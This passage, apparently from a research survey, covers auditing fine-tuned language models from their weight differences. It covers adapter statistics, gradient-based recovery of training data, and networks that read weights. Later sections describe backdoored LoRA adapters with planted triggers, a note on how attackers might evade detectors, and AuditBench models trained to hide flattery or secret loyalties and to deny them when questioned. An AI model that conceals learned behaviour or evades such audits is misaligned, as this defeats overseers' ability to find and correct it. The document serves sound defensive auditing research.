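The contrast is much larger for subject matter. The weight changes from two SFT runs on different samples of the same instruction data had a cosine of 0.189 on Qwen and 0.420 on SmolLM2. The cosine between changes from instruction data and changes from Wikipedia or code never exceeded 0.006.

### Comparing directions with known adapters

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about weight statistics. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model:

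- Ten came from ordinary SFT on good answers.
- Eight came from DPO with inverted harmlessness preferences, which rewards harmful answers.
- Six came from DPO with inverted helpfulness preferences.
- Ten came from activation steering, which involves no gradient descent. Paul measured how the model's activations differed between contrasting texts and wrote that difference directly into an adapter.
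- Four were left over from a pilot study.

For each adapter, Paul calculated statistics of size, shape and direction. The direction statistics were cosines between the adapter's strongest output patterns and those of an average SFT adapter. A simple classifier used these statistics to tell the categories apart, and its AUC was 1.00 for all six pairs of categories tested. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one category above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier also separated the two kinds of DPO, which differed only in their preference data.

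The results fit Altaf's because Paul's classifier relied mostly on direction, and direction relative to a known reference carries information that shape lacks. Direction statistics had about ten times the average weight of shape statistics and thirty times that of size statistics. Paul also found that the main axis along which the complete DPO updates varied separated the two objectives perfectly and was unrelated to the length of training. Shape alone had also separated the objectives in a pilot, but six adapters are too few to outweigh Altaf's controlled comparison.

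Still, Paul's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the test set had only two to five adapters per category. All the DPO adapters had inverted preferences and all the SFT adapters had good answers, so a classifier that seems to detect harmful training may only be detecting DPO. The comparison between the two kinds of DPO avoids this problem, but Paul reports a single random seed and 200 training examples for the DPO runs, so adapters in the same category were probably near-copies that differed mainly in how long they had trained. Rane's perfect score likewise depended on having another adapter trained on the same data.

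Paul also tested whether the weights predicted behaviour. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's estimated probability that an adapter had "drifted" had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between SFT and DPO adapters. The classifier gave the inverted-helpfulness adapters a probability of drift close to 1, yet models with those adapters complied with only 15% of harmful requests, compared with 11% for ordinary SFT and 27% for inverted harmlessness.

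A classifier trained only on SFT and DPO adapters gave every steering adapter a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. All the steering adapters had made the model incoherent, so working ones might score differently. Still, a monitor that gives a broken model a lower drift score than a working one is no use for detecting unfamiliar methods. The weights did contain enough information to detect steering, since a classifier whose training data included steering adapters identified new ones perfectly.

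The auditor of the purchasing assistant could use the same idea without a classifier. They could fine-tune separate copies of the original assistant on supplier brochures, completed orders and invented ratings, then see which update has the highest cosine with Δ. Judging by Altaf's figures, this could work if one of the candidates is close to the original data, but nobody has yet tested it on different kinds of training that produce the same preference.

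### How reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning

Size is the most obvious difference. In the published models that Shiromani measured, SFT moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, while DPO and RL mostly moved them by about 0.1% or less. But size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a short SFT run with a low learning rate could easily look like DPO.

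Shiromani therefore proposes a measure called leverage, which is how much an update changes the model's next-token probabilities compared with a random update of the same size. Measuring leverage requires running the model on some texts. Leverage was about 5 for SFT, 400 to 1,500 for RL and 400 to 23,000 for DPO. In controlled experiments where SFT and DPO had moved a small Qwen model equally far, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. On another small model, the developers' own DPO recipe had about five or six times the leverage of a plain DPO recipe, so the recipe can matter more than the method.

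Most research on RL updates concerns verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that this kind of RL left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. The difference comes largely from rounding. RL usually needs a low learning rate to stay stable, so many of its updates are too small to alter a weight stored in bfloat16. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change. A large share of unchanged weights is therefore evidence of small steps, which are common in RL but not unique to it.

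Zhu and colleagues also found that RL avoids the weights that contribute most to a layer's strongest patterns, while SFT changes them. Five RL runs with different data and algorithms altered many of the same weights. In one set of attention weights, pairs of runs shared an average of 58% of their altered weights, compared with the 43% expected by chance. The location of the changes would therefore help an auditor recognize RL, but would reveal little about what the model learned.

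Other studies disagree about what the updates have in common. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of different RL models point in unrelated directions, while those of SFT models converge on shared ones. The RL finding is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts and with different signs. The SFT finding is harder to reconcile with Altaf's near-zero cosines between SFT on instructions and training on other text. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) contradicts Zhu and colleagues, reporting that SFT and RL rotate a layer's patterns in virtually the same way. Its evidence is weaker, because the paper is a draft that still contains to-do notes.

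Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, studied 12 series of models and found no clean geometric split between SFT and RL. Their most striking example is a pair of models, one trained with SFT and the other with RL, whose updates from Qwen3-14B are nearly identical in size and direction. However, Qwen3-14B may be the wrong starting model. Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point for both, and found that 68% of the RL model's weights still matched it, which would be very unlikely if training had started from Qwen3-14B. If they are right, both updates measured by Qi and colleagues include the entire difference between Qwen3-14B and its base, and would look alike however the two models were trained.

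They also found that when RL followed SFT, the RL update was between 0.4% and 17% of the size of the SFT update and nearly at right angles to it. An auditor with only the first and last versions of a model would therefore see mostly the SFT update, even if RL had caused the behaviour in question.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most informative experiment on why the methods differ. They trained adapters for eight models on mathematics problems and tracked a version of effective rank based on squared singular values. Under RL it fell during training at every learning rate. Under SFT it rose at moderate learning rates, after an initial dip. They then moved from SFT to RL one ingredient at a time:

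| Training | What changes from the row above | Effective rank at moderate learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | | Rises |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Source of the answers | Rises |
| The same, with the average reward subtracted | Wrong answers now count against the model | Falls |
| Full RL | The model writes new answers as it learns | Falls |

The difference appears in the third row. The algorithm samples several answers to each question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, so training pushes the model towards better-than-average answers and away from worse ones. The shape of the update reflects this subtraction rather than the use of rewards itself. If the developer of the purchasing assistant had used the answers that users liked as demonstrations, the update would probably look like SFT, even though users' ratings had shaped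 it.

### Detecting poisoned adapters

Security researchers use the same statistics to look for backdoors. An attacker can publish an adapter that works normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to find such adapters without running them. Their triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of the training examples contained one.

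A classifier was given five statistics from each of four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, two measures of how concentrated the singular values were, and one measure of how extreme the largest entries were. It was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested on 50 new ones of each kind. The method made no mistakes on any of three model families, though each family needed its own classifier.

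In one of these models, part of the planted content could sometimes be read from the weights by listing the 20 tokens that the strongest output pattern of one matrix promoted most. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a token from the planted "HACK" output ranked around fifth on average. With 1% poisoned, it was usually missing from the list.

Which statistics work seems to depend on how the researchers made the adapters, so an auditor who had only one of the following studies could easily choose the wrong statistic. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm was the weakest of their five statistics, with an average AUC of about 0.6 when used alone. But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple norms separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly.

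Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two triggers for training and testing, and assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to spread the backdoor over more singular values. Their perfect score therefore doesn't show that the detector would recognize a new type of attack, and Paul's failure with the steering adapters is a reason to doubt that it would.

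## Searching for texts whose gradients point along the difference

An investigator without comparison models can learn little about subject matter from the size, shape and direction of Δ. They can instead calculate the direction in which training on any ordinary text would move the base model's weights, and search a large collection for texts whose direction is similar to that of Δ.

### Scoring one text

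A single training step on a text x moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(x; θ0). The score of x is the dot product of this step with Δ, leaving out the constant η:

s(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ0)·Δ

If the score is positive, a small step on x would bring θ0 closer to θ1. Take a model with two weights and Δ = (2, 1):

| Text | Step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
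| C | (−1, 0) | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −2 |

A low score doesn't prove that a text was absent. C may have been in the training data if enough texts like A outweighed it.

The score also approximates how much the loss on x falls when the weights move from θ0 to θ1, provided the move is small. An investigator can therefore estimate the score without computing gradients, by running both models on x and subtracting the loss at θ1 from the loss at θ0. The approximation becomes less accurate for larger moves, because the gradient at θ0 only describes how the loss changes near θ0.

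Researchers first used scores like this to choose training data. Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024) describes a method for developers who have a few handwritten examples of a task and a huge collection of possible training texts. It estimates how one training step on each text would change the loss on the handwritten examples, and keeps the texts that would lower it most. To study a changed model, investigators can run the same search with Δ in place of the handwritten examples.

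### Choosing a set of texts

The obvious next step is to keep the k texts with the highest scores, but this tends to produce a lopsided set. Suppose the collection contains many texts like A and B, and the investigator wants three:

| Texts chosen | Sum of steps | Dot product with Δ | Cosine with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.89 |
| A, A, B | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |

The three highest-scoring texts are all like A, and training on them would not change the second weight. The second set has a lower total score, but its gradient points exactly along Δ. *Influential Language Data Selection* (2024) describes the same problem in ordinary data selection, where texts with similar gradients duplicate each other. It adjusts the scores after each choice to deal with this.

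A greedy search adds one text at a time, always taking the one that most improves the set so far. It can avoid the problem if it measures improvement by the cosine. In the example, it takes A first (cosine 0.89), then B (0.95), then another A (1). With the dot product it would take A three times, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so earlier choices don't affect later ones.

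Morris and colleagues used a greedy search in SELECT, the method behind the news classifier trained on Wikipedia passages. It works as follows:

1. The changed model labels the candidate texts. A Wikipedia passage doesn't come with a news category, and without a label there is no loss to differentiate.
2. The investigator mixes θ0 and θ1 in various proportions to get points on the straight line between them. These stand in for the checkpoints that the developer didn't publish.
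3. At these points, the investigator computes each candidate's gradient for the last layer only, which saves a great deal of computation.
4. Multiplying by a random matrix shrinks each gradient to 4,096 numbers. Such a projection roughly preserves dot products, so the investigator can still compare directions after shrinking Δ in the same way. Even with 512 numbers, SELECT did better than choosing texts at random.
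5. The greedy search builds a set whose combined gradient matches the shrunken Δ.

The objective as printed in the paper sums the similarities of individual texts, which would make the greedy search identical to keeping the k texts with the highest scores. The two methods behaved very differently in the experiments, so the search presumably normalises the combined gradient, as the cosine does. Keeping the highest-scoring texts gave the lowest accuracy of all the methods. Forcing the selection to be balanced across categories helped a lot, but accuracy was still lower than with random selection on all three classification tasks. SELECT chose a balanced set without this constraint.

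### Substitutes for the training data

To test the selected texts, Morris and colleagues trained the base model on them and compared the result with the changed model. AG News contains news stories in four categories, and DBPedia contains encyclopaedia entries in fourteen categories. They measured the language model Llama-3.2-3B by perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each position.

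| Test | Random texts | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

Training on random Wikipedia passages brought the classifier to 65.6% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four news categories. Those passages can only have taught it the categories through their labels, which came from the changed model. Much of the recovered ability therefore came from those labels, and SELECT's search along Δ added another 14.5 points.

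A poor choice of collection doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap on DBPedia. In a separate comparison with GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was 60.3% with candidates from DBPedia itself and 59.4% with candidates from Natural Questions, a set of Wikipedia passages. Morris and colleagues suggest that 1,000 texts are too few to cover so many categories. But a collection can also be too narrow. With film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as the candidates, accuracy fell to 36.3% on AG News and 11.3% on DBPedia.

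Morris and colleagues also measured how closely the selected texts resembled the true data. They represented each text as a point whose position reflects its meaning, then calculated how far one set of points would have to move to cover the other. Selecting by gradient hardly changed this distance, which in one comparison was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for the selected ones. By comparison, the distance fell to 0.685 when they gradually replaced a recovered set with true examples. In the Llama experiments, the texts from each selection method also shared about as much vocabulary with the true data, even though those selected by gradient trained a much better model.

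Texts that can replace the training data therefore needn't resemble it. The auditor of the purchasing assistant might find a thousand web pages that make the original assistant favour the same supplier when it is trained on them. Those pages might not even mention the supplier. Finding them would prove that they are sufficient to create the preference, but it would give the auditor very little evidence about whether staff had pasted in brochures.

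The results are better when the collection includes the true training data. Morris and colleagues mixed the real training examples with varying numbers of other texts, so that the real ones made up about 10% to 90% of the candidates. As this share rose, the selected texts trained a better model and came closer to the true data. They conclude that an outsider may be able to locate leaked training data inside a public dataset. But a random selection would also contain more true examples as their share rose, so the trend alone is weak evidence that the gradients located them.

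The optimiser matters too, because Δ is a plain sum of gradients only under the simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and AdamW also adds weight decay. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, texts chosen by SELECT gave a perplexity of 1.97 when the changed model had been trained with SGD, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW, all well below the 3.42 for random texts. Morris and colleagues attribute AdamW's poorer result to weight decay, which changes the weights in ways unrelated to the texts. This matters to the auditor because AdamW is a very common choice for language models.

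### Estimating proportions instead

The average over many texts of one category may be more reliable evidence than any individual text. WARP, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate the proportions of news topics, scores texts much as SELECT does but does not pick out a training set.

The investigator needs a list of the possible categories and some labelled examples of each. WARP first creates 15 pseudo-checkpoints, evenly spaced mixtures of the two models:

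θ̃ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1, with α between 0 and 1

At each pseudo-checkpoint θ̃, WARP computes every example's gradient and scores the example by projecting its training step onto the direction from θ̃ to θ1. If the pseudo-checkpoints lie on a straight line, this direction is always that of Δ, so they differ only in where the gradient is taken. An example that would have pushed the base model strongly towards θ1 may have little effect near the end of the line, where the model has already learned what the example teaches. WARP rescales the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint to run from 0 to 1 and averages them within each category. This gives a table, the "footprint" of the training data, with one row per category and one column per pseudo-checkpoint.

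There are two ways to turn this table into proportions. The simpler one averages each row to get a single score m_k for category k, and then applies a softmax:

share of category k = exp(m_k/τ) / (exp(m₁/τ) + … + exp(m_K/τ))

The temperature τ controls how uneven the estimated shares are. If four news topics have average scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 gives shares of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, while a temperature of 1 gives 28%, 26%, 23% and 23%. Δ does not determine which temperature is right, so the ranking of the categories is better supported than the percentages.

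The other way is to train a small neural network to convert footprints into proportions, which requires comparison models. For each dataset, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models on different mixtures of 5,000 examples. They trained the network on 32 of these models and tested it on the other 8, rotating until every model had been used for testing. The table gives the average error in percentage points over four datasets, using the better kind of mixing for each model.

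| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with softmax | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with trained converter | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Trained converter, real checkpoints | 7.4 | 12.1 |

Huang and colleagues give slightly higher errors for the trained converter, 4.8 and 11.7 points, in the abstract on their workshop's website, so small differences in this table shouldn't count for much.

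Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular example. To estimate proportions with it, the researchers measured how much the loss on each example fell between the base and changed models, and counted an example as a member if the fall exceeded a threshold. This is similar to WARP because, for small changes, the fall in loss is approximately the gradient score. The similarity may explain why the results are closer than the averages imply. The trained converter had the lower error in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and membership inference did in the other four. On BERT, membership inference also beat the softmax version on average. It had an advantage, though, because the researchers set its threshold to maximise detection accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers for at least some examples.

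Another weakness, hidden by averaging over datasets, is that the best version of WARP on GPT-2 did only slightly better than guessing equal shares on ten categories of Yahoo questions, with an error of 6.3 points compared with 6.9. This matters because a company's chats could easily cover more than ten subjects.

On both models, a straight line between the initial and final weights gave better results than real checkpoints, which is surprising because the checkpoints record the actual path of training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise. Each real checkpoint is affected by the latest batches and changes in the learning rate, whereas scores along a straight line vary smoothly. The noise may be hard to filter out for a converter trained on only 32 models, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the softmax version involves no training and also did worse with real checkpoints.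 On BERT, its error with them was 21.4 points, worse than random guessing. When the researchers interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line, the trained converter did worse than with real checkpoints. The straight-line results are encouraging for auditors because they suggest that losing the intermediate checkpoints may do little harm.

*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) estimates domain proportions without gradients, using the difference between two models' log-probabilities on texts from each domain. In a test on CodeNanoGPT, a small model with known training proportions, the estimates captured the overall pattern but not the exact values. The method is meant to find a mixture that makes one model behave more like another, and training on the estimated mixture did this better than training on the original proportions of the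 Pile, a large public text collection. As with SELECT, a mixture can work well for training without matching the proportions originally used.

### What the search takes for granted

SELECT and WARP both return an answer even when the candidates they are given leave out some or all of the training data. SELECT always finds some best-matching set in the collection, and WARP's proportions always add up to 100%. If the auditor lists purchasing, travel and scheduling, but the assistant also learned from jokes, WARP will divide the jokes' share among the three listed subjects.

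WARP's categories were also unusually well defined, because Huang and colleagues used the class labels that came with each dataset, such as news topics or Yelp review ratings. Someone investigating deleted chats would have to invent the categories and write or borrow examples of each. The models were small by current standards. BERT and GPT-2 had little more than 100 million weights each, and the largest Llama model had 3 billion.

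For the purchasing assistant, the most important point is that all these experiments used an ordinary supervised loss, in which each example makes some text or label more probable. The auditor's brochure and copied-order explanations fit that description, but the thumbs-up clicks may not.

### Candidates for preference and reward training

To search for preference data, the investigator needs candidates of a different form: a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. An early DPO step moves the weights roughly along the difference g_better − g_worse introduced above, or g⁺ − g⁻ for short. In the simplified model of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), every pair starts with the same weight, ½, and loses weight as the model learns to favour the better answer. At the base model, the step is then proportional to

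(β/2)(g⁺ − g⁻)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The score of a pair is the dot product of this step with Δ. An investigator could take pairs of answers with no ratings attached and use the sign of the score to guess which answer the lost training favoured.

By the formula, the score of a pair is β/2 times the difference obtained by subtracting the worse answer's score from the better one's, with each answer treated as a demonstration. A search over pairs at θ0 therefore uses no more information about Δ than a search over single answers. In the earlier example, where Δ = (2, 1), if g⁺ = (1, 0), g⁻ = (−1, 0) and β = 1, the step for the pair is ½[(1, 0) − (−1, 0)] = (1, 0), the same as the step for text A. If the assistant had learned to recommend the supplier by copying completed orders, preference pairs whose better answer names the supplier would still score highly. High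 scores would show what the assistant had come to favour, but not that anybody had rated its answers.

Methods for choosing preference data already include most of the steps this search needs. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) selects pairs whose DPO step points along the gradient of a known measure of usefulness. Replacing that gradient with Δ would make it a method for investigating changed models. A version that needs less compute could use losses instead of gradients. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, when two models are one training step apart, the difference in their loss on a pair rises and falls with the pair's gradient-based score. The paper argues that this is a reasonable approximation in practice, because preference training usually includes a penalty for moving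 far from the starting model. Neither method targets Δ, and Huang and colleagues leave preference training to future work. They are unsure whether a straight line between two models is still a useful substitute for the real path when training had stages with different objectives.

For RL, a candidate consists of a prompt, an answer and a reward. In the common versions, the step is roughly A·g, where A is the reward minus the average and g is the same kind of direction as before. Because the model writes its own answers in RL, the base model can supply realistic candidate answers for the early part of training, so the investigator doesn't need a web collection that contains similar text. But the investigator still lacks the prompts and the rewards. Since A is unknown, the investigator can only compute g·Δ and treat a positive value as evidence that training treated such answers as better than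 average. A demonstration with the same wording would produce the same sign.

Attributing behaviour to RL data is hard even for developers who kept everything from training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores rollouts, the answers a model generates during RL, by the dot product of their gradient with a target gradient. The target comes from a validation set that the developer chooses, and the paper warns that noise in this set makes the scores less accurate. An investigator would use Δ as the target, which contains noise from the whole training run. According to *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), researchers had tested earlier gradient-based attribution mostly in static, supervised settings, and no known RL test reported how much the results varied between repeated runs.

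A human reader may also learn little from preference pairs that score well. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines logit-linear selection, a method for choosing pairs that starts from an instruction describing a trait and keeps the pairs for which adding the instruction most increases a model's preference for the better answer. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but training a model on them with DPO, without the instruction, produces the trait. A search for pairs that match Δ could select pairs of this kind, and an auditor reading the top hundred might see nothing about suppliers. The paper's own method, SALVE, recovered prompts describing the hidden trait from such pairs, so an automated search may be able to summarise a set of examples that a human reader can't.

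## Training a second network to read the weights

SELECT and WARP both start with texts and compare them with Δ. Another approach starts with the weight differences of many comparison models. Researchers pair each weight difference with a description of that model's training, which may be a label such as "medical text" or a full answer in sentences. They then train a second network, the reader, to produce the description from the weight difference. An investigator can give the trained reader the Δ of a changed model whose training data are lost.

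Rane's classifiers were a small version of this approach, using 36 adapters and a few weight statistics chosen in advance. Larger projects train on about 500 to 100,000 models, and many of their readers use the directions of the weight change as well as its size. In terms of Bayes' rule, the training collection provides evidence about likelihoods, and its mix of models also sets the reader's prior. If most of those models were trained on news, the reader will tend to predict "news" when the weights provide little evidence.

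### One adapter, many files

Most of these collections consist of adapters, which are cheap to train and store. An adapter file stores the thin matrices B and A separately, and many different files have the same product. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = B(MM⁻¹)A = BA

Here are three files that make exactly the same change to a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| File | Rows of M | Rows of the stored B | Rows of the stored A | Rows of the product |
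|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (3, 3), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (−3, 0), (0, −1) | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (3, 0), (0, 1) |

Files 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of −1, even though the resulting models are identical. A network trained on the raw numbers may therefore learn quirks of the files instead of properties of the models.

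Multiplying B by A removes the ambiguity, but the product can be more than a hundred times larger than the file. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this by computing the singular value decomposition directly from the thin matrices:

1. Write B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each R is a small r × r matrix.
2. The product is then BA = Q_B(R_B R_Aᵀ)Q_Aᵀ. Decompose the small matrix in the middle, which has the same nonzero singular values as BA.
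3. Multiply its output patterns by Q_B and its input patterns by Q_A to get the patterns of BA.

All three files in the table give singular values 3 and 1 with the same patterns. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged, so W2T chooses the signs by a fixed rule. It then turns each part (u, v, σ) into a token for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The Transformer combines the parts within each weight matrix, then combines the results across matrices to predict the label.

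Putterman and colleagues solved the problem differently in GLNet, a network whose output can't depend on M. Its linear layers multiply B only from the left and A only from the right. This turns BM into CBM and M⁻¹A into M⁻¹AD, where C and D are matrices that GLNet learns. When GLNet finally multiplies the two together, M and M⁻¹ cancel.

### Faces, birds and emotions

Han and colleagues compared W2T and GLNet with networks that take the raw weights as input. They used three collections of adapters, two for the image generator Stable Diffusion and one for Llama-3.2-3B. Each network had to predict properties of the data used to train adapters that were not in its own training set. The scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

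| Properties to predict | Training data of one adapter | W2T | GLNet | Best raw-number network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 facial attributes | 21 photos of one person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 312 bird traits | One photo of a bird | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 28 emotions | One short text | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

On the face collection, W2T gave the correct sex for 98% of the people. When the researchers fed it the raw B and A instead of the decomposition, its scores fell close to those of the raw-number networks, so most of its advantage there comes from handling the symmetry.

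On text, which matters most for the purchasing assistant, W2T did only slightly better than guessing. The comparison with images isn't quite fair, because each emotion adapter was trained on its one text only one to four times, sometimes at a very low learning rate, while the image adapters trained for 100 to 250 steps. Some of the emotion adapters may hardly have changed, so the poor score is weak evidence about an assistant trained on months of chats.

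W2T did much better at estimating how well a language adapter works. On 10,000 adapters trained with different settings on the same school science questions, its accuracy predictions were off by only 0.3 percentage points on average. Duszenko and Bielak released an even larger collection for images in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, with 100,000 adapters covering 264 classes.

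### Readers that answer in sentences

A fixed list of attributes is not much help to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. In *LoRAcles*, Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take in adapter weights and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Training such a model requires descriptions of thousands of adapters, which would take far too long to write by hand. The researchers instead trained each adapter on a small set of ordinary pretraining documents and used questions and answers about those documents as the labels.

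In the project's *LoRAcles* data collection, each adapter was trained on 1 to 22 documents. One adapter was trained on four civil engineering texts, including a news report about a sinkhole in Atlanta. The answer to its question is a short phrase naming the topic, "Infrastructure repair and construction projects". Other questions call for a detailed description, a list, or a yes or no.

The *LoRAcle* model card, for a version built on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B, explains how the weights enter the reader:

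1. Each adapter in the collection trains for 16 steps on its documents.
2. A program finds the 16 strongest patterns in the change to each of seven kinds of weight matrix in each of 48 layers. It keeps the input patterns for some kinds of matrix and the output patterns for the others. This gives 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 patterns.
3. The reader is a copy of the base model with an adapter of its own. Its prompt contains 5,376 placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the program adds one pattern to the activations at each placeholder, rescaled to match their size.
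4. A question follows, and training adjusts the reader's adapter to make the correct answer more probable.

The program computes the patterns from ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ. Both depend only on the product BA, so M no longer matters. But replacing ΔW with −ΔW also leaves both unchanged, so this reader receives identical input for an update and its opposite. In Altaf's DPO experiment, only a measure that kept the sign of the change could separate real preferences from half-swapped ones. A reader of this design is therefore a poor choice for finding out whether training rewarded or penalised praise for a supplier. W2T preserves the sign because it keeps both u and v for every part.

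The model card also reports a wrong-model control on 181 adapters that the reader had never seen. The loss on the correct answer was 1.80 with the right adapter's patterns, 2.49 with random patterns and 2.68 with another adapter's patterns (perplexities of about 6, 12 and 15). Swapping the patterns doesn't change the question, so hints in its wording can't explain the gap. The loss was also higher with another adapter's patterns than with random ones, which suggests that the reader relies on the patterns it receives.

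This control measures the probability the reader assigns to a correct answer, not how often it writes one. According to the card, the reader reliably recovers the subject and style of the training but can attach facts to the wrong names. For the purchasing assistant, it might correctly report praise for a laboratory supplier but name the wrong company.

Schamphelaere and colleagues used up to 100,000 adapters to train their main readers for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. These readers could detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that look unrelated to it. They were also the first tool with real success describing backdoor triggers that depend on the meaning of a prompt. They still make things up. They also report only the most prominent changes, which makes them less useful for models with broad training.

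### Models trained to hide what they learned

Schamphelaere and colleagues report the best results so far on *AuditBench*, Anthropic's benchmark for tools that uncover hidden behaviour. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some behaviours appear in most conversations and others only in particular contexts. Anthropic also made a second set from a smaller Qwen3 model.

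Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model to conceal it. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) describes the procedure for the Qwen set. The model first learns the behaviour from transcripts of conversations or from synthetic documents. It then learns not to confess when questioned, through SFT or through KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single examples marked as desirable or undesirable. The undesirable examples for KTO are transcripts in which the model confesses, and the desirable ones are edited versions in which it does not.

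Anthropic compares tools by giving them to an AI agent that investigates each model and tries to identify its hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* reports that tools with access to a model's internals helped mainly on the easier models. Tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often didn't make the agent more successful. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

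The available scores for LoRAcles measure the reader without an agent. They come from an experiment on the amount of training data, so the full versions may do better. According to the model card *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, a reader trained on 2,500 adapters gave at least one correct answer for 8 of the 56 models, and one trained on 25,000 did so for 17. The first reader got 4.8% of all its answers right, and the second got 9.8%. The improvement was uneven, since training on 5,000 adapters gave 8.3% and training on 7,500 gave 7.1%. These percentages are the better guide to how useful the readers would be, because an auditor who doesn't already know the hidden behaviour can't pick out the one correct answer among many wrong ones.

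These scores are also weak evidence of whether a reader can find the cause of a behaviour. An answer such as "this model flatters its users" counts as correct whether the flattery came from transcripts or from documents. The same models could be used in a harder test, where the reader has to tell apart the four known training histories for each behaviour.

### Reading or guessing

A network trained to read weights can sometimes get answers right while ignoring the weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a small language model to simulate tiny transformers from their weights. In an early test, they gave it one block's weights and input, and its accuracy stuck at 45%. Because the block adds its result to its input, a classifier that used only the input got 45.1%. The model had learned this shortcut instead of learning to use the weights. It reached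 99% only after the researchers broke the calculation into steps and left some of them to ordinary code.

Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to detect tampering. Its input is a single network of about 2,000 weights, with no base model for comparison, and it isn't designed to recover training data. It was trained on about 4,400 networks with various deliberate defects but no backdoors. On new networks, its AUC was 0.93 for a standard type of backdoor and 0.81 across four types, including some designed to avoid detection. On the faintest type, its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the better of two hand-made statistics. It may therefore detect unfamiliar attacks better than the spectral statistics used on adapters. However, at the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks.

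General-purpose language models may take a different shortcut by relying on their knowledge of famous datasets. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read weights directly and name the game a small network had learned to play, but could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. To find out what such reading involves, Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights on five datasets. In each prompt, Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of a classifier's weights as text, rounded to three decimal places, without naming the dataset or its classes. Claude had no tools and could not run the network.

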